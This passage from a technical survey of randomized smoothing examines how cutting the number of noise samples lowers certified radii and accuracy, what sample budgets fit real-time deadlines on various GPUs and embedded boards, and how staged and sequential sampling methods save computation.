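The formula is about right at 100 samples, too pessimistic below that and too optimistic above it, especially on ImageNet. It reaches zero at 29 samples. (The normal approximation is only meant for 30 or more, so the budget of 25 is strictly outside its range, but the formula is already far off at 50.)

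The third step causes the pessimism at small budgets. Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1 and flattens towards one half, so a straight line drawn at a high p_A falls much faster than the curve. The first step errs in the opposite direction for very stable images. With 100 samples, the image with p_A = 0.99 keeps 58% of its radius under the exact bound. The normal approximation gives 74%, and the straight line then lowers this to 48%. The fit at 100 samples is good in large part because these errors happen to cancel.

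The optimism at large budgets comes mainly from treating h as a constant. Its formula is

h(p) = [p^(−0.365)(1 − p)^0.5 + p^0.5(1 − p)^(−0.365)] / [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135],

which equals 12.6 at p = 0.8, falls to 9.6 at 0.95, and then climbs to 11.8 at 0.99, 20.6 at 0.999 and 40.5 at 0.9999. It grows without limit as p approaches 1. An image with a p_A of 0.9999 has a true radius of 3.72σ, but 1,000 samples cannot certify more than 2.46σ, which is 66%. The formula gives 83%.

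The most stable images contribute most to the average radius. Sun and colleagues note that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. For these images, the loss depends on the ceiling on the radius, which rises much more slowly than the 1/√n term shrinks. Going from 10,000 samples to 100,000 raises the ceiling by 19%, but according to the formula it adds only 4% to the average radius.

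Seferis and colleagues also conclude that the loss does not depend on the noise level, because σ cancels out of the ratio, but it cancels only if p_A has the same distribution at every noise level. On CIFAR-10, the loss from cutting 10,000 samples to 1,000 falls as the noise grows, from 19% at σ = 0.12 to 17%, 14% and 13% at successively higher levels. This is probably because more noise leaves fewer images with a p_A close enough to 1 to reach the ceiling.

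### What the average hides

A smaller budget shrinks some radii proportionally more than others. It removes all certificates above the ceiling and those of images whose p_A is barely above one half, and slightly reduces the remaining radii. For this reason, *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) objects to equal cuts for all images, calling the resulting declines in radius "unpredictable".

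Cutting the budget reduces certified robustness most at large radii. For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 1.00, the table lists the smallest number of unanimous votes that can certify each radius and the certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues measured at that radius with 100,000 samples.

| Radius | Certified accuracy at n = 100,000 | Fewest samples that can certify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32.6% | 40 |
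| 1.5 | 26.0% | 100 |
| 2.0 | 19.4% | 301 |
| 2.5 | 14.8% | 1,109 |
| 3.0 | 12.2% | 5,114 |
| 3.5 | 9.0% | about 29,700 |

With 1,000 samples, this classifier keeps 76% of its average certified radius, but its certified accuracy is zero at radii of 2.5 and above. The average certified radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The part of the curve beyond the ceiling covers a wide range of radii at low accuracy, and it makes up about two thirds of the area lost. Losing it would hardly affect someone who needs a radius of 1.0, but someone who needs 3.0 could no longer certify any images.

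The 20% figure probably understates the loss for better classifiers. All of the measurements by Seferis and colleagues use classifiers trained with plain Gaussian noise. Newer training methods push more images towards a p_A of 1, and those images lose the most radius when the budget is cut. Sun and colleagues give CIFAR-10 figures at σ = 0.50 for CAT-RS, a method that treats easy and hard training images differently. With 100,000 samples, it certifies 27.1% of images at a radius of 1.5, compared with 9.4% for plain Gaussian training. With 1,000 samples, both figures are zero because the largest radius that can be certified is 1.23. Going by the published accuracies, about a tenth of the Gaussian classifier's average radius lies above that limit, compared with about a fifth for CAT-RS.

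### A bound on lost certified accuracy

For an application with a fixed target radius, the loss of certified accuracy at that radius is a better guide than the average. Seferis and colleagues bound this loss by z/√n. Under the normal approximation, an image with a true radius of at least r misses a certificate of that size only if its p_A exceeds the required Φ(r/σ) by less than z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), which is at most z/(2√n). If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the share of images within that margin is at most z/√n. The bound is 33 percentage points at 100 samples, 10 at 1,000 and 3 at 10,000.

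In their experiments, the loss averaged over all radii stayed below this bound. They present the bound as a conservative estimate of the trend and warn that it isn't guaranteed to hold for other classifiers.

The bound can fail badly at particular radii. On ImageNet at σ = 0.50, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 falls from 28.6% with 100,000 samples to zero with 1,000, a loss nearly three times what the bound allows. The bound fails because it assumes that p_A is spread evenly. If it were, only 1.4% of images would have a p_A above 0.993, the highest lower bound on p_A that 1,000 samples can give, but roughly a third of images do for this classifier.

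Choosing the noise level to suit the budget can avoid much of the loss. At a radius of 0.5, the best ImageNet classifier with 100,000 samples uses σ = 0.25 and certifies 49.4% of images. With 100 samples, the largest radius this classifier can certify is 0.38, so it certifies no images at 0.5.

With 100,000 samples, the classifier with σ = 0.50 certifies 45.8% of images at a radius of 0.5. With 100 samples, it can still certify that radius if at least 95 votes agree. An image whose true radius is 1.0 or more has a p_A of at least 0.977, so it gets those 95 votes at least 97% of the time. Since 37.2% of images have certified radii that large, certified accuracy at 0.5 should stay at about 36% or higher. A thousandfold cut in samples would then reduce certified accuracy at this radius by at most about 13 percentage points. This figure is calculated from published accuracies, not measured, but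 it shows how much the loss depends on the choice of σ. The 2024 experiments compare budgets at a fixed noise level, which makes the loss at a small radius look worse than it needs to be. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, which would avoid the problem if researchers repeated it for each budget.

### The 2025 scaling law

In their 2025 paper on vision-language models, Seferis and colleagues restate both results under weaker assumptions. The formula for the average radius is unchanged, but it now requires only that most images have a p_A above 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the values above that can have any distribution. Allowing any distribution is valid but not really new, since the 2024 proof already did so for values above 0.8. Lowering the threshold depends on h still being close to 12.14 at 0.7, but h is 18.7 there, so an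 image with p_A = 0.7 loses about one and a half times as much of its radius as the law implies.

The paper adds a version for comparing two finite budgets. If n is the smaller and N the larger, the ratio of the average radii is about

(1 − 1.64 · z/√n) / (1 − 1.64 · z/√N).

Comparing two finite budgets is more practical than comparing one with infinitely many samples, because both radii can be measured. For 100 and 10,000 samples, the ratio is 49%. The paper states that the same ratio holds for individual images, but this claim is much less accurate. With the exact bound and typical vote counts, cutting the budget from 10,000 to 100 samples leaves the image with p_A = 0.99 with 61% of its radius and the one with p_A = 0.75 with 40%.

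The new result on certified accuracy is sounder than the old one because it bounds only the average loss by z/√n, not the loss at every radius, and doesn't need p_A to be evenly spread. But the average is over thresholds Φ(r/σ) spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, which gives large radii very little weight. The radii that 1,000 samples cannot certify, from 2.46σ upwards, correspond to 1.4% of that range, so a classifier could lose every certificate at those radii and the average would barely change.

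The experiments also go beyond ordinary image classifiers to LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The paper adds noise to the input image, and a separate model sorts the answers into harmful and harmless. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 100 samples gave about 60% of the average radius from 1,000 samples and about 50% of the radius from 10,000, compared with 56% and 49% from the formula. Budgets of 80 to 100 samples lost around 10% of the certified accuracy reached with 1,000 and 15% of that reached with 10,000, well within the bound. As with the image classifiers, the measured radii were larger than the formula's at small budgets. The pattern held at two other noise levels, with a second model (Llama 3.2) and with a different set of images.

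This agreement suggests that the halving at 100 samples is fairly general for systems whose p_A values cluster near 1. It is weaker evidence about larger budgets, because the comparison stops at 10,000 samples and the formula's errors on ImageNet are clearest in comparisons with 100,000 samples.

Seferis and colleagues suggest saving computation by testing a classifier with as few as 100 samples per image and using the law to extrapolate to a larger budget. This might work for an average over many images, but it is risky for a single image. If all 100 votes agree, the certified radius is 1.50σ, and the law predicts 3.08σ with 10,000 samples. But an image with p_A = 0.99 gets 100 unanimous votes 37% of the time, and its radius cannot exceed 2.33σ. The failure probability α does not cover the risk that an extrapolated radius is too large.

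A developer who can do one large run before deployment doesn't need the law. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, estimated with about 100,000 samples per image. Anyone can then use those estimates and the exact bound to calculate the expected certified accuracy for any smaller budget and any radius. Cohen and colleagues made a similar projection in 2019 for their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, assuming that the vote shares would stay the same as the number of samples changed.

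## What counts as real time, and how many samples fit into it?

A system works in real time if every answer arrives before a deadline that its surroundings impose. The deadline ranges from a few milliseconds to several seconds, depending on the task. For a given deadline, the sample budget depends on the device's throughput. Published throughputs for ordinary photographs run from about 800 to about 85,000 copies a second, and much of that range comes from the software, numerical precision and choice of network rather than the chip.

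### Where deadlines come from

A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 ms. If one device has to certify every frame, it has at most 33 ms for each, or the queue of waiting frames keeps growing. At 15 frames a second, the limit is 67 ms. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) gives that rate as an example for its suite of speed tests for car computers.

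A moving machine's deadline depends on how far it may travel before it reacts. At 100 km/h, a car covers 0.9 m in 33 ms, 2.8 m in 100 ms and 28 m in a second. It would cover 3 km in the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed for one certificate in 2019. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s travels 3 cm in 33 ms.

The classifier gets only part of the reaction time, because planning and mechanics also take time. *DrivingBench* (2026), a test in which vision-language models drive a real Toyota Corolla, illustrates both delays. The fastest model took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a command, and by then the car had moved about 4 m since the last image the model had seen, which implies roughly walking pace. At 100 km/h, the same delay would mean 136 m. Once a command arrived, the steering wheel of the rolling car took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of the turn.

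On a production line, the deadline and the time available per item can be very different. Suppose a belt moving at 1 m/s carries ten parts a second past a camera, and a gate 2 m further on pushes out the defective ones. The verdict on a part can take up to 2 seconds, but a single device has only 100 ms per part if it is to keep up with the belt. Twenty devices taking turns could spend the full 2 seconds on each part.

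People waiting for an answer usually tolerate longer delays. MLPerf, the benchmark family run by the industry consortium MLCommons, sets limits for such services. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists current limits of 12 seconds in the server test and 1.5 seconds in the interactive test for Qwen3-VL, a large model that processes images and text. Limits for plain image recognition have been much tighter. According to NVIDIA, a server running ResNet-50 in the benchmark's first round had to answer 99% of requests within 15 ms. The 2024 edition of MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* kept that limit and allowed 100 ms for RetinaNet, an object detector.

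These limits apply to a single run of the network. A certificate takes at least ten runs, so a system that only just meets its limit has no time left to certify its predictions.

### Average latency, tail latency and hard deadlines

A good average doesn't guarantee that a system meets its deadline. Shojaei and colleagues ran SSD, an older object detector, on synthetic driving images of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, using one H100 data-centre GPU. It took 76–78 ms on average, but the 99.9% tail latency, the time within which 99.9% of answers arrive, was 103–107 ms. (They used a shared server, which probably made the slowest runs slower than they would be on a dedicated car computer.)

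At 30 frames a second, a system that meets its deadline 90% of the time misses it three times a second. At 99% it misses the deadline every 3.3 seconds, and at 99.9% every 33 seconds. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for edge devices, meaning computers close to where the data is produced, uses 90% when the device handles one image at a time. The equivalent page for cars, also called *Benchmark Suite Results*, uses 99.9%.

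A hard deadline allows no late answers. Shojaei and colleagues write that emergencies on the road impose hard limits, but a benchmark can only estimate how often a system breaks them. They chose the 99.9th percentile of latency because estimating a more extreme percentile takes many more runs, and they wanted a submission to take about a day instead of weeks. One of their tests sends 100,000 images at a fixed rate, so about 100 answers can be slower than the published latency.

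Randomized smoothing handles hard deadlines better than most computations do. A detector that runs out of time produces no result, but the certification algorithm can stop at the deadline and compute its bound from the copies it has already classified. If a frame is processed slowly, its certificate arrives on time but with a smaller radius. The guarantee still holds as long as the stopping time depends only on the clock, not on the votes.

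If the software can't stop early, the developer has to plan for slow frames. SSD's tail latency was about 1.4 times its average. At that ratio, a sample budget that exactly fills the deadline on average would have to shrink by more than a quarter to fit at the tail latency.

### The budget equation

The sample budget that fits into a deadline is

n = throughput × (deadline − overhead).

The overhead includes generating the noise, moving data to the chip and running everything else that shares the chip. If the time between images is shorter than the deadline, as on the production line, it replaces the deadline when a single device processes every image.

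Generating noise takes little time if the graphics card does it. The RTX 5090, a desktop card released in 2025, can classify about 190 noisy photographs in 33 ms. The noise for those photographs consists of 28.6 million random numbers, which take up 114 MB at 32 bits each. *Benchmarking Nvidia RTX 5090* (2025) lists the card's memory bandwidth as 1,792 GB a second, so writing the numbers to memory takes less than 0.1 ms.

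A core of the main processor that draws 100 million Gaussian numbers a second would need 0.29 seconds to generate the noise, nearly nine times the deadline. Sending the finished copies to the card would take another 3.6 ms at 32 GB a second, the nominal speed of a common connection (PCIe 4.0 with 16 lanes). The original image is only 0.15 MB and arrives in a few microseconds, so the program should send it once and make the copies on the card.

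The running time of the rest of the perception system is harder to keep small. A road-sign classifier needs a detector to find the signs first. NVIDIA lists 2.1 ms per image for a medium-sized version of the detector YOLO11 on an H100, which leaves most of a 33 ms frame free. MLCommons (2026) chose a larger version for its object-detection benchmark. SSD at full camera resolution takes more than two frames on the H100 before any certification starts. Shojaei and colleagues describe SSD and DeepLabv3+, which labels every pixel of an image, as one to two orders of magnitude too slow for real-time driving at that resolution.

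Those camera images have 165 times as many pixels as the 224 × 224 photographs in most smoothing experiments. At 75 ms per pass, even ten noisy copies of a full frame would take 0.75 seconds. Real-time certification is therefore realistic mostly for small crops, such as a single sign.

Every crop also needs its own certificate, so if a frame contains five signs, each gets a fifth of the samples. Multiple cameras divide the budget the same way. The 3D driving models in MLPerf Automotive take six images at a time, and dividing 190 samples among six images leaves about 32 for each. This reduces the largest radius from 1.81σ to 0.86σ.

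Overhead reduces the largest certifiable radius more when the sample budget is small. Suppose other tasks take 10 ms of a 33 ms frame. On the RTX 5090, the budget drops from 191 samples to 134, and the largest radius falls by 9%, from 1.81σ to 1.64σ. On a system that can fit only 27 samples into the full frame, the budget would drop to 19, and the largest radius would fall by about a third, from 0.75σ to 0.51σ.

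The equation treats throughput as a constant, but throughput tends to fall as the deadline gets tighter. MLCommons tells testers to expect a system's throughput in the ResNet-50 server test to be about 80% of what it reaches without a time limit, and less than 50% on some systems. The effect can be far larger for models that generate text. NVIDIA reports that eight B300 GPUs running Qwen3-VL process 116 queries a second under the 12-second limit and 13 under the 1.5-second limit.

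### What research code manages

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* gives some of the most recent timings for ordinary randomized smoothing, which it uses as a baseline. Certifying one image with 100,000 samples on A100 server GPUs took 9.8 seconds for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110 and 123.5 seconds for ImageNet with the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

The paper also reports times for CIFAR-10 classifiers on two small computers. A Jetson Orin Nano, an NVIDIA board for robots and other embedded devices, took 91.8 seconds with ResNet-110 and 33.3 seconds with SqueezeNet, a compact network. A Raspberry Pi 4, using only its CPU, took 690.9 seconds with SqueezeNet and 240.2 seconds with ShuffleNet, another compact network.

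Dividing 100,000 by these times gives the throughput. The next table shows how many samples fit into three deadlines, assuming no overhead. The number in brackets is the largest radius those samples can certify at α = 0.001, which requires the classifier to give every copy the same label.

| Device and network | Samples per second | In 33 ms | In 100 ms | In 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server, ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 10,200 | 340 (2.05σ) | 1,020 (2.47σ) | 10,200 (3.20σ) |
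| A100 server, ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 810 | 27 (0.75σ) | 81 (1.39σ) | 810 (2.39σ) |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 1,090 | 36 (0.94σ) | 109 (1.54σ) | 1,090 (2.49σ) |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet (CIFAR-10) | 3,000 | 100 (1.50σ) | 300 (2.00σ) | 3,000 (2.83σ) |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet (CIFAR-10) | 145 | 5 (none) | 14 (0.28σ) | 145 (1.68σ) |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet (CIFAR-10) | 416 | 14 (0.28σ) | 42 (1.03σ) | 416 (2.13σ) |

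The table does not account for choosing the class. Using the same copies to choose the class and certify it, with α halved, lowers the 27-sample entry from 0.75σ to 0.69σ and the 340-sample entry from 2.05σ to 2.01σ.

This code can barely certify photographs at 30 frames a second, even on a server. If one of 27 votes differs from the rest, the certified radius falls from 0.75σ to 0.54σ. The paper does not state how many A100s worked on each image, so the throughput of a single GPU may be even lower.

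The small boards do better than one might expect only because CIFAR-10 images, at 32 × 32 pixels, have about a fiftieth as many pixels as the ImageNet photographs.

### What optimised inference manages

Manufacturers tune their code for speed much more than researchers who compare certification methods, who have little reason to do so. The next table repeats the calculation with published throughputs for 224 × 224 photographs, except for Swin-Base, for which NVIDIA gives only a sequence length of 384. None of these tests involved certification, but training a network on noisy images instead of clean ones doesn't change how fast it runs.

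| Device and network | Samples per second | In 33 ms | In 100 ms | In 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 data-centre GPU, ResNet-50 | 84,500 | 2,820 (2.81σ) | 8,450 (3.15σ) | 84,500 (3.77σ) |
| B200 data-centre GPU, Swin-Base | 4,890 | 163 (1.73σ) | 489 (2.20σ) | 4,890 (2.99σ) |
| RTX 5090 desktop GPU, ResNet-50 | 5,740 | 191 (1.81σ) | 574 (2.26σ) | 5,740 (3.04σ) |
| Jetson AGX Orin board, ResNet-50 | 6,420 | 214 (1.86σ) | 642 (2.30σ) | 6,420 (3.07σ) |
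| Jetson Orin NX board, ResNet-50 | 2,640 | 88 (1.44σ) | 264 (1.95σ) | 2,640 (2.79σ) |

The H200 figure comes from *AI Inference*, an unofficial copy of an older NVIDIA page, and is the least certain of the five. That page lists 676,219 queries a second for eight H200s under MLPerf's 15 ms limit, and the figure in the table is one-eighth of that. If the figure is right, one H200 could classify the conventional 100,000 copies in 1.2 seconds, and eight could do it in 0.15 seconds. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for the same task in 2019.

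The two figures for embedded boards come from NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* and date from the 2023 round of MLPerf. The page also lists a low-power mode, in which the AGX Orin classifies 3,526 images a second while the whole system draws about 24 W. That still allows 118 samples in 33 ms, so the largest radius is 1.58σ instead of 1.86σ.

In the table, the embedded board is slightly faster than the RTX 5090, a 575 W desktop card, most likely because of software. The board used TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for compiling a trained network for a particular chip, and NVIDIA's MLPerf entries normally run ResNet-50 in 8-bit arithmetic. The desktop test used 16-bit arithmetic in PyTorch, the standard research framework, without compiling the network or otherwise tuning it for the card. *Benchmarking Nvidia RTX 5090* says its results are meant for comparing cards, not for showing each card's maximum performance.

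The same gap appears between the two sets of Jetson results. ResNet-110 performs about 250 million multiplications on a CIFAR-10 image, a sixteenth of what ResNet-50 needs for a photograph. Yet the Orin Nano ran ResNet-110 at only 1,090 copies a second in research code. The Orin NX, a more powerful board from the same family, runs ResNet-50 at more than twice that rate after optimisation. This is probably due in part to ResNet-110's many thin layers, each of which processes a tiny image so quickly that the time spent starting the next layer becomes significant.

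OpenNN, which makes a neural-network library, mentions the same overhead in its tests on CIFAR-10-sized images. Its library ran ResNet-50 at 107,000 images a second in 32-bit arithmetic, compared with about 87,000 for PyTorch, calculated from OpenNN's figures. The smoothing baseline on A100s reached 10,200 images a second with ResNet-110. The networks and GPUs differ, but the gap also suggests that the research timings are far slower than the hardware allows.

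At these throughputs, some devices can classify enough samples for a useful certificate within one video frame. With 100 samples, the ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.50 should still certify about 36% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Classifying 100 samples takes about 17 ms on the RTX 5090, 16 ms on the AGX Orin and 1.2 ms on the H200. On the Orin NX it takes 38 ms, slightly longer than a frame.

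Cheaper car computers are much slower than these devices. According to Shojaei and colleagues, current automotive chips have theoretical peaks of 5 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations a second. ResNet-50 needs about 8 billion operations per photograph, counting multiplications and additions. A chip at the bottom of that range could classify at most about 600 copies a second, or 20 per frame, if it did nothing else and always ran at its peak speed.

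### Why noisy copies of one image batch well

Graphics cards are inefficient at processing one image at a time. For each layer of the network, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory and start a new operation, whether it is processing one image or a hundred. A single image also leaves most of the chip's thousands of arithmetic units idle. With a batch, the chip uses the weights it fetches for many images and keeps more of its units active.

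In NVIDIA's results for ResNet-50 on the Jetson AGX Orin, one image takes 0.64 ms, which would be about 1,560 images a second. MLPerf's multi-stream test, which sends eight images at once, takes 2.18 ms, or about 3,670 images a second. Without a time limit, the board reaches 6,424 images a second, about four times the single-image rate.

An ordinary server has to wait for requests before it can form a batch. NVIDIA says the key to the ResNet-50 server test is to collect as many images as the 15 ms limit allows and then process them together. Randomized smoothing doesn't have to wait, because it makes the whole batch from copies of one image, all the same size. Servers lose 20% or more under a time limit, so smoothing probably loses less than that, at least when the batches are large.

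A batch must still finish before the deadline, and the highest published throughputs often rely on batches too large to do so. NVIDIA lists 9,366 images a second for ViT-Base on a B200, but in batches of 2,048 that take 219 ms. On an H100, it lists 4,992 images a second, and a batch of the same size takes 410 ms. Neither figure shows what these GPUs could do in 33 ms. The RTX 5090 test used batches of 256, which take about 45 ms, so the RTX 5090 entries for 33 ms assume that a slightly smaller batch is equally efficient.

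The Swin-Base result is more directly usable, because its batches of 64 take only 13.1 ms. Results arrive a batch at a time, and two batches finish within 33 ms while a third would finish after 39 ms, so the budget is 128 samples rather than the 163 calculated from average throughput. Batches of 80 would probably use more of the frame time. Since the developer knows the deadline in advance, it makes sense to test several batch sizes and choose the one that completes the most samples in time.

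### Lower precision

Research code usually computes with 32-bit numbers, but most networks work nearly as well with fewer bits. In *Benchmarking Nvidia RTX 5090*, switching ResNet-50 from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic raised throughput from 3,577 to 5,742 images a second. With 1.6 times as many samples, the largest radius that can be certified in 33 ms rises from 1.59σ to 1.81σ. The older RTX 4090 gained proportionally more, going from 2,433 to 4,602 images a second. Many chips can run 8-bit operations at about twice the rate of 16-bit ones, although a whole network seldom speeds up by the full factor.

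Lower precision works well with randomized smoothing because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. A developer doesn't have to show that the 8-bit network behaves like the original, because the certification algorithm estimates p_A from the 8-bit network's own votes. If rounding makes the network less stable under noise, the certified radius shrinks. However, the theorem requires the noise to be Gaussian, so rounding the noise itself can invalidate certificates.

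Converting a trained network to lower precision usually reduces its accuracy on clean images only slightly. MLPerf Automotive allows the conversion as long as the network keeps a set share of its 32-bit accuracy. Shojaei and colleagues set that share at 99.9% for SSD and DeepLabv3+, after their experiments confirmed that such networks can reach it. They had to lower it to 99% for two transformer-based driving models, because published versions that mix 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic kept between 99% and 99.9%.

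Accuracy on clean images doesn't measure how rounding affects the votes under noise. If rounding lowered an image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.985, its true radius would fall from 2.33σ to 2.17σ, cancelling most of the gain from the additional samples. A developer should therefore compare certified accuracy before and after the conversion, using as many samples as each version can process before the deadline.

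Integer-only smoothing replaces the Gaussian noise with discrete noise limited to whole numbers and runs the network entirely in integer arithmetic. Its certificates need a version of the smoothing theorem that covers this discrete noise. The method is mainly useful on small processors that handle fractional numbers slowly or not at all.

### The cost of diffusion denoising

Many of the most accurate smoothed classifiers use a diffusion model to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, usually in order to generate new ones. Certification needs only one pass through the model per copy, because the noise level is known and a rough reconstruction is enough. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned copy, which avoids the loss of accuracy from training on noisy images.

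The time per sample is the two networks' combined time, and the diffusion model takes up nearly all of it. A classifier quickly shrinks the image through its layers and outputs one score per class. A denoiser has to output a complete image, so it does much more of its work at high resolution, and it also has to be large to be able to reconstruct any photograph. A widely used diffusion model for 256 × 256 ImageNet photographs performs roughly a trillion multiplications per pass, about 250 times as many as ResNet-50.

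If the diffusion model used the RTX 5090 as efficiently as ResNet-50 does, the card could process about 23 copies a second, less than one per video frame. Ten copies, the fewest that can certify anything, would take 0.4 seconds, and 100 would take over 4 seconds. Even at the H200's much higher rate, only 11 copies would fit into a 33 ms frame.

NVIDIA's figures for Stable Diffusion XL, a commercial image generator, point to a similar order of magnitude. A B200 produces about two pictures a second with it. If each picture takes 30 passes, the GPU completes about 60 passes a second, or two per frame. The comparison is rough because the model is built for larger pictures than certification needs.

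A fast classifier behind the denoiser barely changes these numbers. To save time, a developer has to use a smaller denoiser or train one network to classify noisy images directly. Direct training brings back the accuracy loss that denoising avoids, but it is the only one of these approaches with published throughputs high enough to process 100 samples within 33 ms on a single desktop or embedded device.

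## Can the number of samples follow the difficulty of the image?

With a fixed budget, the classifier labels as many noisy copies of an obvious image as of a borderline one. Adaptive methods count the classifier's votes as they arrive and stop once there are enough to reach a conclusion. They can save most of the computation if the application only requires checking whether the certified radius reaches a value r chosen in advance, but they save much less if it requires the radius itself. Both savings are averages, while meeting a hard deadline depends on the slowest image.

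### Deciding is cheaper than estimating

Suppose the application needs r = 0.5σ. An image qualifies if its p_A is at least Φ(0.5), or about 0.691. It makes no difference whether p_A is 0.9 or 0.9999, so the program can stop sampling as soon as it has ruled out every value below 0.691.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest samples on average for such a decision. It compares two candidate values, here the image's p_A and the threshold q = Φ(r/σ). A score starts at 1. Every vote for the top class multiplies it by p_A/q, and every other vote multiplies it by (1 − p_A)/(1 − q). When the score reaches 1/α, or 1,000, the votes fit p_A a thousand times better than they fit q, and the test stops. The logarithm of the score grows by an average of

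D = p_A ln(p_A/q) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − q))

per vote, so the test takes about ln(1/α)/D samples. The table applies this to r = 0.5σ, with an error rate of 0.001 both for certifying an image and for rejecting it.

| p_A | Decision | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | reject | 38 |
| 0.60 | reject | 370 |
| 0.68 | reject | 22,600 |
| 0.70 | certify | 40,200 |
| 0.72 | certify | 3,550 |
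| 0.80 | certify | 230 |
| 0.90 | certify | 55 |
| 0.99 | certify | 22 |

The image with p_A = 0.99 takes only slightly more than the 19 unanimous votes that any certificate of this size requires. When p_A is close to the threshold, halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Nobody can run the test in exactly this form because p_A is unknown, but practical methods come fairly close to these numbers.

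Estimating the radius, unlike testing a fixed one, takes the most samples for the most stable images, because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1. An image with p_A = 0.9999 passes the 0.5σ test after about 20 samples, but even 10,000 can certify a radius of at most 3.20σ, when the true radius is 3.72σ. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, Voráček found that narrowing p_A to an interval 0.03 wide took about 21,000 samples on average, and an interval 0.01 wide took about 200,000.

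Certifying an image takes few samples only at moderate radii. At r = 3σ, every certificate needs at least 5,114 samples, however stable the image is. Clear failures can still be rejected quickly, after about 20 samples for an image with p_A = 0.9.

### Why repeated looks need a correction

The Clopper–Pearson bound has an error rate of at most α for one test at a sample size fixed beforehand. If a program recomputes the bound after every batch and stops the first time it exceeds the target, each check adds another chance of a false certificate. With four independent tests at α = 0.001, the probability of a false certificate can approach 0.004. If the program could keep adding samples and checking without limit, an image that falls short of the threshold by a small enough margin would almost certainly pass at some point, because the observed share keeps drifting above and below the true one.

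If 100,000 copies turn out to be too few, the program also can't simply draw more and test again, because, as Voráček points out, the first test has already used up α.

### Sampling in stages

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) divides α among a few tests planned in advance. The recommended procedure has four stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies.

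1. A pilot of 100 copies picks the candidate class, as in the standard procedure.
2. The first stage draws 100 fresh copies and computes a lower bound on p_A with an error rate of α/4. If the bound gives a radius of at least r, the procedure certifies the image and stops.
3. Otherwise it computes an upper bound on p_A. If even that gives a radius below r, more sampling is unlikely to help, and the procedure abstains.
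4. If neither bound settles the matter, the next stage repeats both tests with its own, larger set of fresh copies. After the fourth stage the procedure abstains.

The four error probabilities add up to at most α, so the guarantee is as strong as the standard one. An error in the upper bound can only cause a certificate to be withheld. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 because the stricter error rate requires about 20% more unanimous votes for the same radius.

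On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, a classifier trained with Gaussian noise certified 60% of the images. The first stage settled 75.4% of the images, the second 16.0%, the third 5.6% and the last 3.0%. Each image needed about 4,900 copies on average, a twentieth of the usual number. The 3% of images that reached the last stage account for about 80% of those copies. At r = 0.75, which is 3σ, the first two stages have too few copies to certify anything, and the saving falls to a factor of 5.9.

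Horváth and colleagues also use ensembles, which average the scores of several networks. This raises p_A for many images and moves them away from the threshold. With a different training method, the number of copies at r = 0.25 fell 34-fold with one network and 55-fold with ten. But each copy must pass through up to ten networks in the ensemble. By their timings, certifying with the ensemble should still take about five times as long as with the single network when both use staged sampling.

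### Bounds that hold at every moment

Voráček replaces the planned stages with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals for p_A that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. The program can check the interval after any sample and stop once it lies entirely on one side of q. He gives two constructions and proves both valid.

The first uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of any error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. It computes a new interval only when the number of samples has doubled, at 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and gives the k-th interval an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)). These rates sum to α even if the sampling never ends. Between updates, the last interval remains valid. At 1,024 samples, the tenth interval has an error rate of α/110, which replaces ln(1/α) = 6.9 with ln(110/α) = 11.6.

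Doubling keeps this cost low. Testing after every sample would mean dividing α among far more tests, and the widths of the intervals would then contain a term in log t, where t is the number of samples so far. With doubling, the width is proportional to

√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t),

and no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate. In his experiments, Voráček updates more often, each time the sample has grown by 10%.

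The second construction is a betting game. For each possible value p of the top class's probability, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every vote. A winning stake on the top class pays 1/p times the amount, and a winning stake against it pays 1/(1 − p) times, so the odds are fair if p is the true probability. In that case, no strategy can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 1/α to at most α. If the gambler turns 1 unit into 1,000, we can therefore reject p at α = 0.001.

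The gambler stakes a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) on the top class, where H is the number of the t votes so far that went to that class. This fraction is close to the observed share, and adding ½ to each outcome's count keeps the gambler from going bankrupt by betting everything on one outcome. The gambler's wealth equals the score from Wald's test with this running estimate in place of the unknown p_A. To decide on a single radius, the program only has to follow the game for p = q.

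When p_A is unknown, clear images need only a few more samples. At r = 0.5σ, the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 after 25 unanimous votes, compared with the 19 needed in a single planned test. The increase is larger for the image with p_A = 0.72, where the betting method should take roughly 5,600 samples instead of the 3,550 for Wald's test. The calculation adds almost nothing to the running time, because the developer can work out the votes needed at each sample size in advance and store them in a table.

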